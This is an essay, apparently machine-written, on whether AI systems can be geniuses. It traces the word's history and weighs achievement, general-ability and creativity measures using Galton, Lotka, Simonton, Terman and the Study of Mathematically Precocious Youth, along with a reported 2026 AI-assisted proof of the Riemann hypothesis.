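# Whether an AI system can be a genius, and what the word means

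## How people use the word genius

Genius is a word of praise for a person, mind or work of the highest originality and worth. English speakers readily apply it to Shakespeare, Mozart, Newton and Einstein, but they agree far less about what these people have in common. Some scholars point to their works, others to an unusually powerful general intelligence or a special way of creating. A few hold that a genius is just someone other people have agreed to call one.

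Since 2024 people have also applied the word to AI systems, largely because of a phrase used by Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he forecasts "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning millions of copies of an AI model smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields. Amodei defines these systems by their intelligence and the tasks they can do, but journalists stretched the claim a little. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) paraphrased it as "Nobel Prize-winning genius", and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘Country of geniuses in a data center’*, reported it under a headline about the brainpower of 50 million Nobel Prize winners. Critics do not accept that great intelligence amounts to genius.

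In *The Einstein AI model*, Thomas Wolf expects "a country of yes-men on servers" instead of a country of geniuses. Wolf, who co-founded the model-hosting company Hugging Face, complains there and in Fortune (2025) that current AI systems produce plausible answers but do not ask original questions. The novelist Christopher Beha goes further in The Salt Lake Tribune's *A.I. isn’t genius. We are* (2024), where he sees little reason to think any computer program is capable of genius. The columnist in The Korea Times' *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (2026) questions how much a country of geniuses could do even if it existed, an objection that does not depend on what "genius" means. Los Alamos, where the United States gathered its best physicists to design the atomic bomb, took 4 percent of the Manhattan Project's budget, while the plants that made uranium and plutonium took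 80 percent.

Wolf and Beha both wrote before the mathematical results of 2026, and the dispute over the word "genius" now concerns finished work as well as forecasts. That November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof that he had worked out with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reports that Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, replied that AI still cannot drive a car unaided, which most 17-year-olds learn to do in 20 hours.

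### The history of the word

The Latin *genius* is related to a verb meaning "to beget". In a passage from *Divine Fury*, his history of the idea, reprinted in The Marginalian (2013), the historian Darrin McMahon notes that the first recorded user of the word was the comic playwright Plautus, more than 2,000 years ago. A Roman's genius was a spirit that accompanied him from birth, and his household honoured it on his birthday. Every man had one, so it did not set him apart from others. Amanda Foreman (2017) writes in *Historically Speaking* that genius in antiquity was a divine spirit and had nothing to do with talent or effort.

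The Greeks had a similar notion, the *daimon*, and Socrates claimed that one visited him throughout his life. Beha stresses that the spirit gave him no knowledge and mostly warned him against doing certain things. The Romans used a separate word, *ingenium*, for inborn cleverness. The modern English word combines the ability that *ingenium* named with some of the supernatural glamour of the attendant spirit.

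In the eighteenth century, people went from saying that someone had a genius to saying that someone was a genius. Samuel Johnson's dictionary of 1755 listed the protecting spirit, "a man endowed with superior faculties", and mental power as separate senses. According to Library Journal's *Divine Fury*, McMahon attributes the change to critics no longer thinking of art as imitation. When painters and poets were expected to copy nature and the best ancient models, the best artist was the best copyist, and a work without precedent had no special merit. Once critics valued creation over copying, they needed a word for people who could create.

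Two British writers supplied much of the theory. The poet Edward Young, in *Conjectures on Original Composition* (1759), compared an original work to a plant that grows from the root of genius, and an imitation to an article manufactured from other people's materials. The Scottish philosopher Alexander Gerard, in *An Essay on Genius* (1774), defined genius as the faculty of invention, which enables a person to make new discoveries in science or original works of art. He complained that even careful writers confused it with mere capacity, the ability to learn what others have found. Immanuel Kant later tied genius to making new rules for art.

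The Nation's *What Is the Genus of Genius?* describes the stern plaster busts of Beethoven and Chopin that used to sit on top of pianos as relics of the cult of genius that followed. According to Beha, the Romantics even took a marked lack of aptitude for mathematics as a good sign, because they regarded mathematics as rule-following. They also set individual genius against the factory and the calculable society, a dispute that Aeon treats as a forerunner of the present one over AI.

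The Victorian scientist Francis Galton gave the word its statistical sense. In *Hereditary Genius* (1869) he ranked people on a single scale of natural ability, using reputation as evidence, and treated the few at the top as geniuses. Unlike Young's genius, who differs from a clever man in kind, Galton's differs in degree, so a researcher can count him. Galton later regretted the title, explaining in the preface to the 1892 edition that he had meant only exceptionally high, inborn ability.

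People still use the word in all these senses, and in much looser ones. The Marginalian notes that people call children's book editors and dogs geniuses. Beha thinks the word has become useless now that the clearest sign of genius is a ten-figure fortune.

### Talent, expertise and high intelligence

Arthur Schopenhauer drew the best-known distinction between genius and talent. He compared talent to a marksman who hits a target others cannot reach, and genius to one who hits a target others "cannot even see" (translation in The Marginalian, 2016). He concluded that the public applauds talent at once, because it can see the target, but takes time to recognize the work of genius. The quotation site WIST (2009) traces the passage to the second volume of *The World as Will and Representation*, in the 1844 edition.

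Zerah Colburn, born in Vermont in 1804, had talent in this sense. When he was about eight, he did mental arithmetic for audiences in London, and contemporaries reported that he found almost at once that 4,294,967,297 is divisible by 641. Leonhard Euler had discovered the same factor in 1732, which disproved Pierre de Fermat's conjecture that every number of the form 2^(2^n) + 1 is prime. Colburn's listeners understood the question and could check his answer with pen and paper. He was remarkably fast at calculations that others could also do, but he left no original mathematics.

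Expertise is reliably superior performance or judgement in one domain, gained through training and experience. The psychologist Anders Ericsson defined an expert as someone who consistently does better than others on tasks representative of the domain. One of his first subjects, Steve Faloon, was an undergraduate with an ordinary memory who practised recalling strings of digits for more than 230 hours. He improved from about seven digits to about eighty, but when the experimenters switched to letters, he could recall only about six. His skill was remarkable but narrow, and people don't call it genius.

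The philosopher Alvin Goldman instead defined expertise by knowledge. In his account, an expert has many more true beliefs about a subject than most people do, and fewer false ones, and can apply that knowledge to new questions. The two definitions usually pick out the same people, but a chess player can win without being able to explain why, and a historian can know a great deal that no contest would measure. Live Science's *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis* makes a related distinction within mathematics between producing theorems and judging which of them matter, and predicts that judgement will be scarcer now that AI systems produce proofs in bulk.

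Wolf offers himself as an example of high intelligence without genius. He was a straight-A student who could predict examination questions, went through a leading French engineering school and was offered a doctoral place at MIT. As a doctoral student, he found that he was a mediocre researcher who could not invent anything beyond minor variations on known theories. His experience illustrates Gerard's distinction between capacity and invention, but it is one man's account of himself and uses school marks as a measure of intelligence. Wolf also cites Einstein's failure in his first entrance examination at the polytechnic in Zurich, which is weak support because Einstein was sixteen, about two years younger than the usual candidate, and did well in mathematics and physics.

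Einstein is a better example of what Wolf thinks was missing. In 1905 Einstein took it as an axiom that light has the same speed for every observer and accepted the consequence that observers in relative motion disagree about which events happen at the same time. Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré already had much of the mathematics, but few physicists were trying to get rid of absolute time, so Einstein came close to hitting a target that others could not see.

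Schopenhauer's contrast has two difficulties. A *New Yorker* article quoted in Curator Magazine's *A Genius for Misery* asks how ordinary people can know that anyone has hit a target they cannot see. Schopenhauer can answer that later generations come to see it, but then contemporaries can never be sure that a living person is a genius. The contrast also excludes people whom good judges call geniuses for solving problems that others could already see. In *The Genius Problem*, Howard Gardner (2026) reports asking the physicist and historian Gerald Holton which of the people he had known was a genius. Holton named Enrico Fermi, because colleagues would bring Fermi a problem that had defeated them, and he would usually come back with a sound solution after an hour or so alone.

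The Riemann hypothesis has been known since 1859, so under Schopenhauer's distinction a proof of it, judged by its target, would be a feat of talent rather than genius, whether a person or an AI found it. A defender of Schopenhauer could reply that reaching a known target sometimes requires ideas that nobody had seen. That seems right to the extent that the proof contains such ideas, which a reader can determine only by studying it.

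### Description and praise

Calling someone a genius both describes and honours them. The New York Review of Books notes that many people now use the word simply to express wonder. People can lose the title because the description was false or because others no longer honour their work, and a list of fallen geniuses that the psychologist Robert Sternberg contributed to Gardner's discussion includes both cases. Elizabeth Holmes, who founded the blood-testing company Theranos, lost the title because her machines did not do what she claimed. Thomas Midgley, who developed leaded petrol and the refrigerants that damage the ozone layer, really was inventive and his inventions worked, but he lost the title because people changed their view of the inventions' worth.

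People also apply the word to different things. Holton applied it to a person, while someone who says that Newton's genius was mathematical is talking about a mind. William Damon, a psychologist who studies people of outstanding moral character, says in the same discussion that he does not think of them as geniuses, yet he calls it "an act of genius" that Nelson Mandela put his former prison guard on stage at his inauguration. If Damon is right, an act can deserve the word when the person does not. Similarly, someone could consider a machine-made proof a work of genius but deny that any genius made it.

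Whether an idea is original depends on whom it must be new to. In *The Creative Mind* (1990), the philosopher Margaret Boden calls an idea psychologically creative if it is new to the person who has it, and historically creative if nobody has ever had it before. Every historically creative idea is also psychologically creative, but the reverse is not true, and the only difference may be that someone else had the idea first. Srinivasa Ramanujan taught himself mathematics in southern India from a few outdated books. His Cambridge collaborator G. H. Hardy estimated that about two-thirds of Ramanujan's best work in India was rediscovery. Those results added nothing to mathematics, but they are still good evidence of an extraordinary mind.

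Four readings of the word follow from these differences.

- On the achievement reading, a genius is someone who has made original, exemplary and lasting contributions to a demanding and valued field, which is close to the definition that the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton gives in Gardner's discussion.
- On the general-ability reading, a genius is someone whose mental power across many kinds of task is far beyond that of other people.
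- On the way-of-creating reading, genius lies in how the work comes about, for example by questioning what everyone has learned or by making new rules.
- On the conferred-title reading, a genius is whoever others have given the name to, or, as Sternberg says, it is "a label".

Amodei and Wolf talk past each other partly for this reason. Amodei's forecast is mostly about ability, while Wolf's complaint is about how something is created, so an AI system could fully meet Amodei's standard and still fail Wolf's.

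### Terms of testing and of AI

General ability, or *g*, is the common factor that psychologists infer from the fact that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Suppose a few hundred people take tests of vocabulary, arithmetic and mental rotation, and the correlation between each pair of tests (a number from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation) is positive. Charles Spearman proposed in 1904 that one factor contributes to every test, alongside something specific to each. If the three tests correlate with *g* at 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, they should correlate with one another at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 and 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. Researchers work backwards from the three observed correlations, calculating the first test's correlation with *g* as the square root of 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42, which is 0.8. With four or more tests, the model can be tested because the observed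 correlations can fail to fit it.

Researchers cannot observe *g* directly, so they infer it from differences in the scores of many test-takers. A good statistical fit does not prove that one mental power lies behind the scores. Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that many small, independent abilities would produce the same pattern if each test drew on many of them. Machines provide the clearest examples of the opposite of general ability. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* uses the example of Deep Blue, a computer that played chess better than any human and could do nothing else.

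A large language model, such as Claude, is an AI system that engineers first train to predict text from a large body of writing and then train further on tasks such as answering questions or writing programs. Developers compare these models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Wolf objects that the hardest benchmarks, such as Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath, consist of closed questions with known answers, the kind of exam he used to excel at. He is right that such tests cannot give credit for asking a question nobody has thought of, but a system that scores highly on them may still be able to ask one.

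A formal proof is written in a language, such as Lean, that lets a computer check every step. Alpöge published his proof of the Riemann hypothesis in this form, and TechRadar's *Claude may have cracked a $1 million math problem* reports that it had passed extensive automated checks by 25 November 2026. The computer checks that the conclusion follows from the axioms. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the conjecture and work out why the conjecture is true. That will take some time, because the proof runs to 17 million lines of code, according to The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, and Alpöge has acknowledged that he does not yet fully understand the mathematics in it.

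## Genius as exceptional achievement

On the achievement reading, someone is a genius because of the work they leave. People already judge the dead this way. Nobody gave Shakespeare or Archimedes a mental test, and biographers know little about how either man thought, but few people doubt that both were geniuses. Readers wouldn't think less of *King Lear* if a historian proved that Shakespeare had a poor memory and could barely do sums. But they would call someone else the genius if she proved that person wrote the plays.

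An opponent can reply that people care about works only because works are evidence of an exceptional mind. On that view, a farm labourer with Newton's mind who never learned to read was a genius whom nobody noticed. The view that genius consists in works implies that he wasn't a genius, though he might have become one. This sounds harsh, but it reserves the word for something anyone can inspect, whereas nobody could find out how many such labourers there were.

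### Galton's measure of eminence

Galton relied on reputation because he had no tests of natural ability. Rebecca Mitchell explains in *Francis Galton's Hereditary Genius, 1869 & 1892* that he worked from biographical dictionaries and obituaries, and defined reputation as "the opinion of contemporaries, revised by posterity". He excluded men who owed their fame only to high office or to one fashionable season in London. He wanted originators to whom the world acknowledged a large debt.

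In *Hereditary Genius*, Galton calls a man "eminent" if he has reached a position that only 250 men in a million, or one in 4,000, attain. He based the figure on several rough counts. One compared 50 distinguished men with the 210,000 males over forty-five who died each year in the British Isles, a rate of 238 per million. He thought he could safely pick the best 50 or 100 out of the 250. He would not extend the group to the best thousand per million, because he thought accident and opportunity had too much influence at that level and he could not tell general eminence from local reputation. One in 4,000 is far more common than genius in the everyday sense. Galton reserved "illustrious" for men who were one in a million or rarer, and many of the men in his book were in that group.

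Galton then had to show that high reputation is "a pretty accurate test of high ability". He argued that nobody earns a very high reputation without very high abilities, and that few people with such abilities fail to earn one. The statistician Karl Pearson, in *Life of Francis Galton*, thought the match between reputation and ability was probably close at the very top and looser in the grades below.

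The second half of Galton's argument, that social hindrances held back only mediocre men, is weaker than the first. He counted only men, and in 1869 no British university gave degrees to women. Reputation also depends on biographers, and Mitchell points out that they followed old conventions, such as the story of the untaught shepherd boy whose drawings astonish a master. A contemporary reviewer complained that scandal about poets' lives had misled Galton when he called them "a sensuous, erotic race".

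Someone who judges genius by works does not have to follow Galton in inferring inborn ability. They need only the weaker claim that, over time, reputation roughly follows the quality of the work.

### How unequal achievement is

Galton noticed that people differ most at the top. Pearson reproduces Galton's table of marks for 200 candidates over two years of the Cambridge mathematics examination, which had a maximum of 17,000 marks. The best candidate beat the second best by more than 2,000 marks, while the lowest 157 candidates were all within 2,000 marks of each other.

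Published work is just as lopsided. In 1926 Alfred Lotka counted the papers of chemists in an index covering 1907 to 1916, and the contributions of physicists listed in a history of their subject. According to the summary in *Lotka's frequency distribution of scientific productivity* (Coile, 1977), the number of people who make *n* contributions is about 1/*n*² of the number who make one. For every 1,000 people with a single paper, there are about 250 with two, 111 with three and only 10 with ten. The series 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … adds up to about 1.64, so people with a single paper make up 1/1.64, or about 60 percent, of all authors.

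The historian of science Derek de Solla Price proposed in 1963 that half the papers in a field are written by a small group of its authors, whose number is the square root of the total. Ten people would write half the papers in a field of 100 authors, and 100 people would write half in a field of 10,000, so output would become more concentrated as a field grows. Later studies have mostly failed to confirm Price's exact figure. His law also does not follow from Lotka's law. If a field has 155 authors who follow Lotka's law and nobody writes more than ten papers, they write 294 papers in total. Under Price's law the top 12 authors would write half of these, but they write only 82, or 28 percent.

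The answer depends heavily on the few most productive people, and Lotka handled the data on them poorly. Bensman and Smolinsky (2017), in *Lotka's inverse square law of scientific productivity*, found that he cut off more of the upper end of his data than modern statistics would allow. Coile adds that later researchers misapplied the law to other fields. The inequality is real, but neither law describes it precisely, least of all at the extreme where a genius would be.

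William Shockley, who shared a Nobel Prize for the transistor, tried to explain the inequality in 1957. *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot*, an ecologist's blog post, sets out his model. To publish a paper, a researcher has to clear eight hurdles:

1. think of a good problem
2. work on it
3. recognize a worthwhile result
4. decide when to stop and write up
5. write adequately
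6. profit from criticism
7. submit the paper to a journal
8. persist in making changes

Shockley supposed that a researcher's output is proportional to the product of the chances of clearing each of eight hurdles. Someone who is 50 percent better than average at all eight would then produce 1.5^8, or about 26, times the average output. If the eight abilities added up instead, the same person would produce only 1.5 times as much. Multiplication also explains why most researchers produce little and a few produce an enormous amount. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, and a sum of many independent quantities tends towards a bell curve, so output tends towards a log-normal distribution.

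If Shockley is right, a researcher can build an extraordinary record without any single extraordinary faculty, but not with a serious weakness. Someone who is average at seven things and a tenth as good as average at the eighth will produce a tenth of the usual output. A commenter on the post notes that collaborators can make up for each other's weak points. Likewise, an AI system that is superb at working on problems but poor at choosing them would achieve little by itself, but might achieve a great deal with a mathematician choosing the problems.

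Cumulative advantage, in which each success makes the next one more likely, could also produce these lopsided figures. For example, an early paper might bring a grant that pays for assistants, who help with the next paper. Two equally able people could then end up with very different records. In 1976 Price showed that cumulative advantage leads to a family of distributions with the inverse-square law as a limiting case.

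### Talent and luck over a career

Lotka, Price and Shockley all counted publications, but publishing a lot does not make someone a genius. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton connects quantity with quality through his equal-odds rule. Under this rule, each work has, on average, the same chance of being a hit, regardless of how many works its creator produces or when in their career they produce it. If one work in fifty is a hit, someone who produces 50 works can expect one hit and 49 misses, and someone who produces 500 can expect ten hits and 490 misses. On this view, great creators have more failures than minor ones because they produce more work.

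In *Quantifying the Evolution of Individual Scientific Impact* (2016), Roberta Sinatra and colleagues followed the careers of 2,887 physicists and counted the citations each paper received in its first ten years. A physicist's most cited paper was equally likely to be the first, the last or any other. Scientists often have their biggest success fairly early because they publish more papers then.

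Luck alone did not fit the data, however. If every paper drew its citations at random from one common pool, a scientist's biggest hit would depend only on how many papers the scientist wrote. In fact, physicists with a very highly cited paper also tended to do better with their other papers. Sinatra and colleagues therefore modelled the impact of a paper as *Q* × *p*, where *Q* is a personal factor that stays constant through the career and *p* is a luck factor that changes from paper to paper. (This *p* has nothing to do with the *p* in Simonton's formula below.)

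*Author Impact* (2020), a survey of ways to predict scientists' influence, gives the formula for *Q*, which amounts to dividing the geometric mean of a scientist's citations per paper by the typical value of the luck factor. Suppose that value is 5. A scientist whose three papers have 10, 100 and 1,000 citations has a geometric mean of 100 and a *Q* of 20. Another, whose papers have 1, 1 and 1,000, has a geometric mean of 10 and a *Q* of 2. Their best papers have the same number of citations, but the second scientist's looks much more like a fluke.

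*Success and luck in creative careers* (2019) applied the *Q* model outside science and got results consistent with those for scientists. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) accepts that *Q* captures differences between people, but also models how impact changes within a career. A person's best works tend to come close together, which a constant *Q* does not account for.

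*Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) questions whether the data require a talent factor at all. The paper starts from an older model in which a scientist picks a few papers at random, cites them and copies some of their references. Papers with many citations appear in more reference lists, so other scientists copy those citations more often, and some papers become famous by chance. The original model conflicts with what Sinatra and colleagues found, but according to the paper, an upgraded version could explain those findings.

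That doesn't show that talent is an illusion, since two different models can fit the same figures. But *Q* is only a name for whatever stays constant about a scientist, which could include a famous laboratory or well-connected friends as well as ability. Citations also measure attention, which is only a rough guide to worth. The model supports the claim that some people reliably produce more influential work than others, but it doesn't explain why.

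### Simonton's formula for a creative idea

Simonton has also tried to define what makes a single idea creative. In *Scientific Creativity* (2021) he scores it with the formula *c* = (1 − *p*)*u*(1 − *v*), where every quantity runs from 0 to 1. Here *p* is the probability, when the person starts on the problem, that they will come up with the idea, *u* is how useful the idea turns out to be, and *v* is how much the person knew about its usefulness beforehand. The three factors represent originality, usefulness and surprise.

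| Case | *p* | *u* | *v* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An unlikely idea that works, to its creator's surprise | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.65 |
| A standard method that an expert applies | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.009 |
| A first guess that happens to be right | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| A perpetual motion machine | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two ideas are equally useful, but the first scores 72 times as high. Because the factors multiply, a zero on any of them makes the score zero. An engineer who solves a quadratic equation with the textbook formula gets the right answer but shows no creativity. Noba, a psychology teaching site, gives the example of a reinforced-concrete parachute, which would be original and surprising but useless. Multiplying the factors also makes highly creative ideas very rare, much as it makes highly productive researchers rare in Shockley's model.

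Tsao, Ting and Johnson (2019), in *Creative Outcome as Implausible Utility*, rework the definition around what people learn from an idea. They define surprise as the change in how useful an idea seems after someone tries it. People learn more from an idea that looked hopeless but turns out to work than from one that everybody expected to work.

Simonton's formula has two limits as a measure of genius. He defines *p*, *u* and *v* from the creator's own point of view and leaves out the later judgement of other scientists, so two people who independently make the same discovery can both get the maximum score, as can someone who makes it a century late. The formula also has no term for how much the problem matters. A burglar who opens a safe on the seven-thousandth combination he tries has found an improbable and fully useful answer without knowing in advance that it would work. He scores close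 to 1, but nobody would call him a genius. The achievement reading has to add that the problem was worth solving and that the solution was new to the world.

Psychologists can only estimate *p* for a person, but researchers can measure something like it in a large language model. The model produces text in small pieces called tokens, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer gives the probability of that exact answer. But this number is tiny for almost any long text, even a dull one. If each of 50 tokens has a probability of 0.5, the whole passage has a probability of less than one in a million billion.

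Simonton's *p* is the probability of an idea, which the model could express in many wordings. A better way to estimate it is to give the model the same problem 1,000 times, sort the answers by meaning and count how many contain the idea. If three do, *p* is about 0.003. The count will vary with the wording of the question, and a hint from the user can raise it a great deal. The estimate also depends on when researchers measure it. Once a model has written several pages of reasoning that lead up to an idea, the idea may be almost certain to come next. Simonton measures *p* from the start of problem solving, so the right figure is the probability before the model begins reasoning.

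Even a very low *p* would not show that an idea is historically creative in Boden's sense, because the model may be repeating an obscure paper from its training data. Researchers would also have to search the literature, as they would for a person's idea. Measuring *v* is harder. Researchers can ask a model to estimate, before any test, how likely an idea is to work, but the estimate may not reflect the information the model used to produce the idea.

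### What follows for AI systems

If genius is judged by works, an AI system is a genius when it has produced works that would earn a person the title. Whether it is conscious is irrelevant. So is LeCun's complaint that AI cannot drive a car unaided, because Beethoven is called a genius for his music, whatever his other abilities. The works must be the system's own, so whether the AI proofs of 2026 count depends partly on how much people contributed to them. If the works must also last, nobody can be sure yet whether an AI system is a genius, but the same is true of living people.

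It is unclear which works count as a single AI system's achievements. Developers often replace a model within months and run many copies of it at once. If each version counts as a separate author, its career is very short. If all the versions a company releases under one name count as one author, the newest gets credit for earlier versions' work. This problem rarely arises with human authors, although critics still argue about whether Homer was one poet or several.

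The obvious objection to judging by works alone is that luck can produce a good work. Suppose each attempt at a major result has a one in a thousand chance of succeeding by accident. A system that makes 1,000 attempts has a 63 percent chance of at least one success, so one success would prove very little. The chance of ten or more accidental successes is about one in nine million. A sustained record therefore practically rules out luck, provided that somebody reports the failures too. The number of systems trying also matters. If millions of them each make 1,000 attempts and newspapers write only about the best one, even a remarkable record could be due to chance.

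Requiring a long record would exclude some people widely considered geniuses. Évariste Galois died at twenty, and his collected mathematics fills about sixty pages. Luck is still not a plausible explanation of his work, because a long and intricate argument fails if any step is wrong. A single difficult work can therefore be evidence against luck, just as a series of easier ones can.

Brute force is a different objection, because a record of successes does not rule it out. At odds of one in a thousand, a system would produce about ten successes in 10,000 attempts and about a thousand in a million. Simonton would not hold the failures against the system. *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity* (Simonton, 2022) argues that his definition implies a process of trial and selection. If creators do not know beforehand which of their ideas will work, they have to produce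 ideas partly blindly and then keep the good ones. Nobody thinks less of Johannes Kepler for spending years trying and rejecting orbits for Mars before he settled on an ellipse.

Brute force also fails on any large problem. There are 10^40 ways to string together ten words from a vocabulary of 10,000, and a machine trying a billion billion per second would take more than 20,000 times the age of the universe to try them all. A system that finds a long proof in a feasible number of attempts must have some way of favouring promising candidates. How much credit it deserves for that depends on how far it improves on blind search, so a claim of achievement should include the number of attempts.

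Kepler also selected among his own hypotheses. He rejected an earlier orbit because it missed the observed positions of Mars by eight minutes of arc, about a quarter of the full moon's width. If a program prints a million conjectures and a mathematician picks out the one that matters, much of the achievement is the mathematician's. A proof checker can do only part of that work, because it cannot judge whether a theorem was worth proving.

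## Genius as general mental ability, and the evidence from people

Samuel Johnson wrote that a true genius is "a mind of large general powers, accidentally determined to some particular direction". If he was right, Newton might equally have become a great judge or general in different circumstances. In the twentieth century, psychologists made Johnson's general powers measurable as a common factor, *g*, which they usually estimate with IQ tests. IQ scores have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so about one person in six scores above 115, one in 44 above 130 and one in 740 above 145. Lewis Terman of Stanford University, who published an influential American version of the test in 1916, classed scores above 140 as genius or near genius.

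By that definition, Marilyn vos Savant, who once held the Guinness record for the highest IQ and wrote a magazine column of puzzles and answers, would be a genius whatever she did with her intelligence. Few people would accept this. Terman's idea is more plausible as the claim that great works in very different fields have a common cause, an unusually powerful general intellect.

There is a good case for treating genius as general mental ability. A physicist, a composer and a novelist all have to master a lot of material, keep several parts of a problem in mind and notice connections that others miss. Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues (2016), in *The relationship between cognitive ability and chess skill*, describe intelligence as the best single predictor of success at school and at work, and cite studies in which its link with job performance does not fade as workers gain experience. If extra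 ability helps at every level, the greatest achievements should mostly come from the most able people. This view does not require ability to be enough on its own. Kell and Wai (2019), in *Right-Tail Range Restriction*, point out that even Galton thought great achievement also took intense energy and persistence.

### Terman's gifted children

In 1921 Terman began searching California's schools for the most intelligent children, in a project he named Genetic Studies of Genius. Most of the children he chose had IQs of at least 135, and the group's average was about 151. He and his successors followed them for the rest of their lives. *Low base rates and a high IQ selection threshold* (Warne, Larsen and Clark, 2020) calls the accomplishments of the 1,528 subjects impressive but short of the pinnacle of human achievement. Many became professors, lawyers and executives, but none won a Nobel Prize.

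Two of the children Terman turned down, William Shockley and Luis Alvarez, went on to win Nobel Prizes. Shockley also proposed the eight-hurdle model of scientific output. Alvarez won the 1968 physics prize for his work on subatomic particles. According to Nautilus, he was about ten when he took Terman's test and scored too low.

This story, which critics of IQ tests often cite, proves less than it seems to. Suppose that one American child in a million of that generation went on to win a Nobel Prize in science, and that children above Terman's cut-off were a hundred times as likely to do so. His 1,528 subjects would then produce 0.15 laureates on average, so the most likely number is zero. A single test also measures a ten-year-old's ability imperfectly, and a child who fell just below the cut-off might have passed on another day. Terman's rejections show that one childhood test is a poor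 way to find future laureates, but not that Shockley and Alvarez had ordinary minds.

Terman's comparison of his successful and unsuccessful subjects is a better objection. Nautilus reports that the men who did well had IQs similar to those of the men who did not. Terman found that the two groups differed more in persistence and self-confidence. Some of the women had no career even with IQs above 180, which counts against Galton's belief that social hindrances held back only the mediocre.

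Lubinski (2016) quotes Terman as conceding in 1954 that intelligence tests do not predict what direction achievement will take, and that interests and special aptitudes help make a scientist or a poet. Terman supported eugenics, and some academics reject his data for that reason, though Warne (2018) considers the usual account of his motives oversimplified. Terman also wrote references for some of his subjects, which may have improved the careers he was studying.

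### What a correlation predicts about geniuses

Terman's results look less puzzling given regression to the mean. People who are extreme on one measure are usually less extreme on another that correlates with it imperfectly. Suppose that ability and achievement correlate at 0.5 across the whole population. If someone is four standard deviations above average in achievement, as about one person in 30,000 is, the best guess is that they are 0.5 × 4 = 2 standard deviations above average in ability, an IQ of 130.

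The IQs of such achievers would still vary widely, with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.5²) × 15, or about 13 points. Roughly one in eight would have an IQ above 145, and just as many would have one below 115. A great achiever with an IQ of 125 is therefore consistent with the view that ability matters a good deal.

The same arithmetic works in the other direction. Terman's children were about 3.4 standard deviations above average in IQ, so their expected achievement was 1.7 standard deviations above average, which is in the top 5 percent of the population. That is the level of successful professionals, which many of the children became.

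The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption. It is close to a traditional estimate for job performance, but Paul Sackett and colleagues argued in 2022 that the true value is nearer 0.3, which would lower the expected IQ of the one-in-30,000 achiever to 118. No one knows whether the correlation is the same at the extremes as in the middle. Because achievement is so skewed, "four standard deviations" has to refer to a person's rank rather than the amount they produce.

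On these assumptions, the most accomplished people are usually clever but rarely the cleverest. A defender of Terman can accept this and still say that ability is one of the main causes of great work, but not that a genius must have an intellect as rare as the achievement. If Shockley was right that the ingredients of success multiply, none of them has to be extreme.

### Cox's IQs for the dead

Terman started with able children and waited to see whether they would produce great works. Nautilus describes the alternative, which is to start with acknowledged geniuses and estimate their childhood IQs from their biographies. Terman had already tried this on Galton, who at the age of four wrote to his sister that he could read any English book and knew a good deal of Latin grammar. IQ then meant mental age divided by actual age, times 100. Terman judged that Galton could do as much as children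 nearly twice his age, and gave him an IQ of almost 200.

His student Catharine Cox applied the method to 301 eminent people born between 1450 and 1850, and published the results in 1926. She took them from a list that ranked people by the space they received in biographical dictionaries. Raters read what was known of each person's early life and estimated one IQ for childhood and another for youth, up to age 26. The averages were about 135 and 145. The correlation between estimated IQ and rank in eminence was only 0.25, and fell to 0.16 once Cox allowed for differences in the quality of the records.

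If a biography contained no evidence of early brilliance, the raters kept the score close to 100. Michael Faraday, a blacksmith's son with little schooling who became one of the greatest experimental physicists, received 105 for his childhood but 150 for his youth. His intelligence probably did not rise by 45 points. The raters had more evidence about his youth. Cox saw this problem and adjusted the scores upwards, but to do that she had to assume that ability was high where records were missing, which was part of what she wanted to find out.

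Biographers also look for signs of precocity once they know that someone became famous, and the raters knew whose childhood they were reading about. Cox's study makes it plausible that most eminent people are well above average in intelligence. Her IQ estimates for individuals, which still circulate in lists of the highest IQs in history, are very unreliable.

### Differences within the top 1 percent

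The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which the psychologist Julian Stanley started in 1971, avoids much of this guesswork. Its researchers gave 12- and 13-year-olds the SAT, an exam for university applicants about five years older. Few children reach the top of the scale, so the test can distinguish the very able from the extraordinarily able. Kell and Wai compare what three groups had achieved by adulthood.

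| Ability at 12 or 13 | Doctorate | Peer-reviewed publication | National Science Foundation grant | National Institutes of Health grant | Patent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least top 1% | 24% | 21.2% | 2.3% | 2.7% | 5.4% |
| At least top 0.5% | 31.4% | 32.2% | 3.8% | 3% | 12.6% |
| Top 0.01% | 44% | 24% | 6% | 3% | 15% |

About 2 percent of Americans have a doctorate and 1 percent have a patent, so all three groups did far better than average. Doctorates, patents and National Science Foundation grants also become steadily more common as the groups rise in ability. But the ablest group published less often than the middle one, perhaps because its members were younger when the researchers counted.

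Lubinski and Benbow (2021), who have long directed the study, argue that other researchers miss such differences because their designs are too weak. They say a study needs a test hard enough to distinguish among the highest scorers, a large sample, several rare or demanding measures of success, and enough years for people to develop expertise. Terman's comparison of his more and less successful men had a long follow-up, but a childhood IQ test could not distinguish nearly as well among the highest scorers.

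The precocious youth study is the best evidence that more ability keeps helping at very high levels. It does not show how much of the benefit comes from ability alone, because children with high SAT scores at 12 often also have educated parents and good schools. A patent is also not a work of genius, and 85 percent of the most able group had none.

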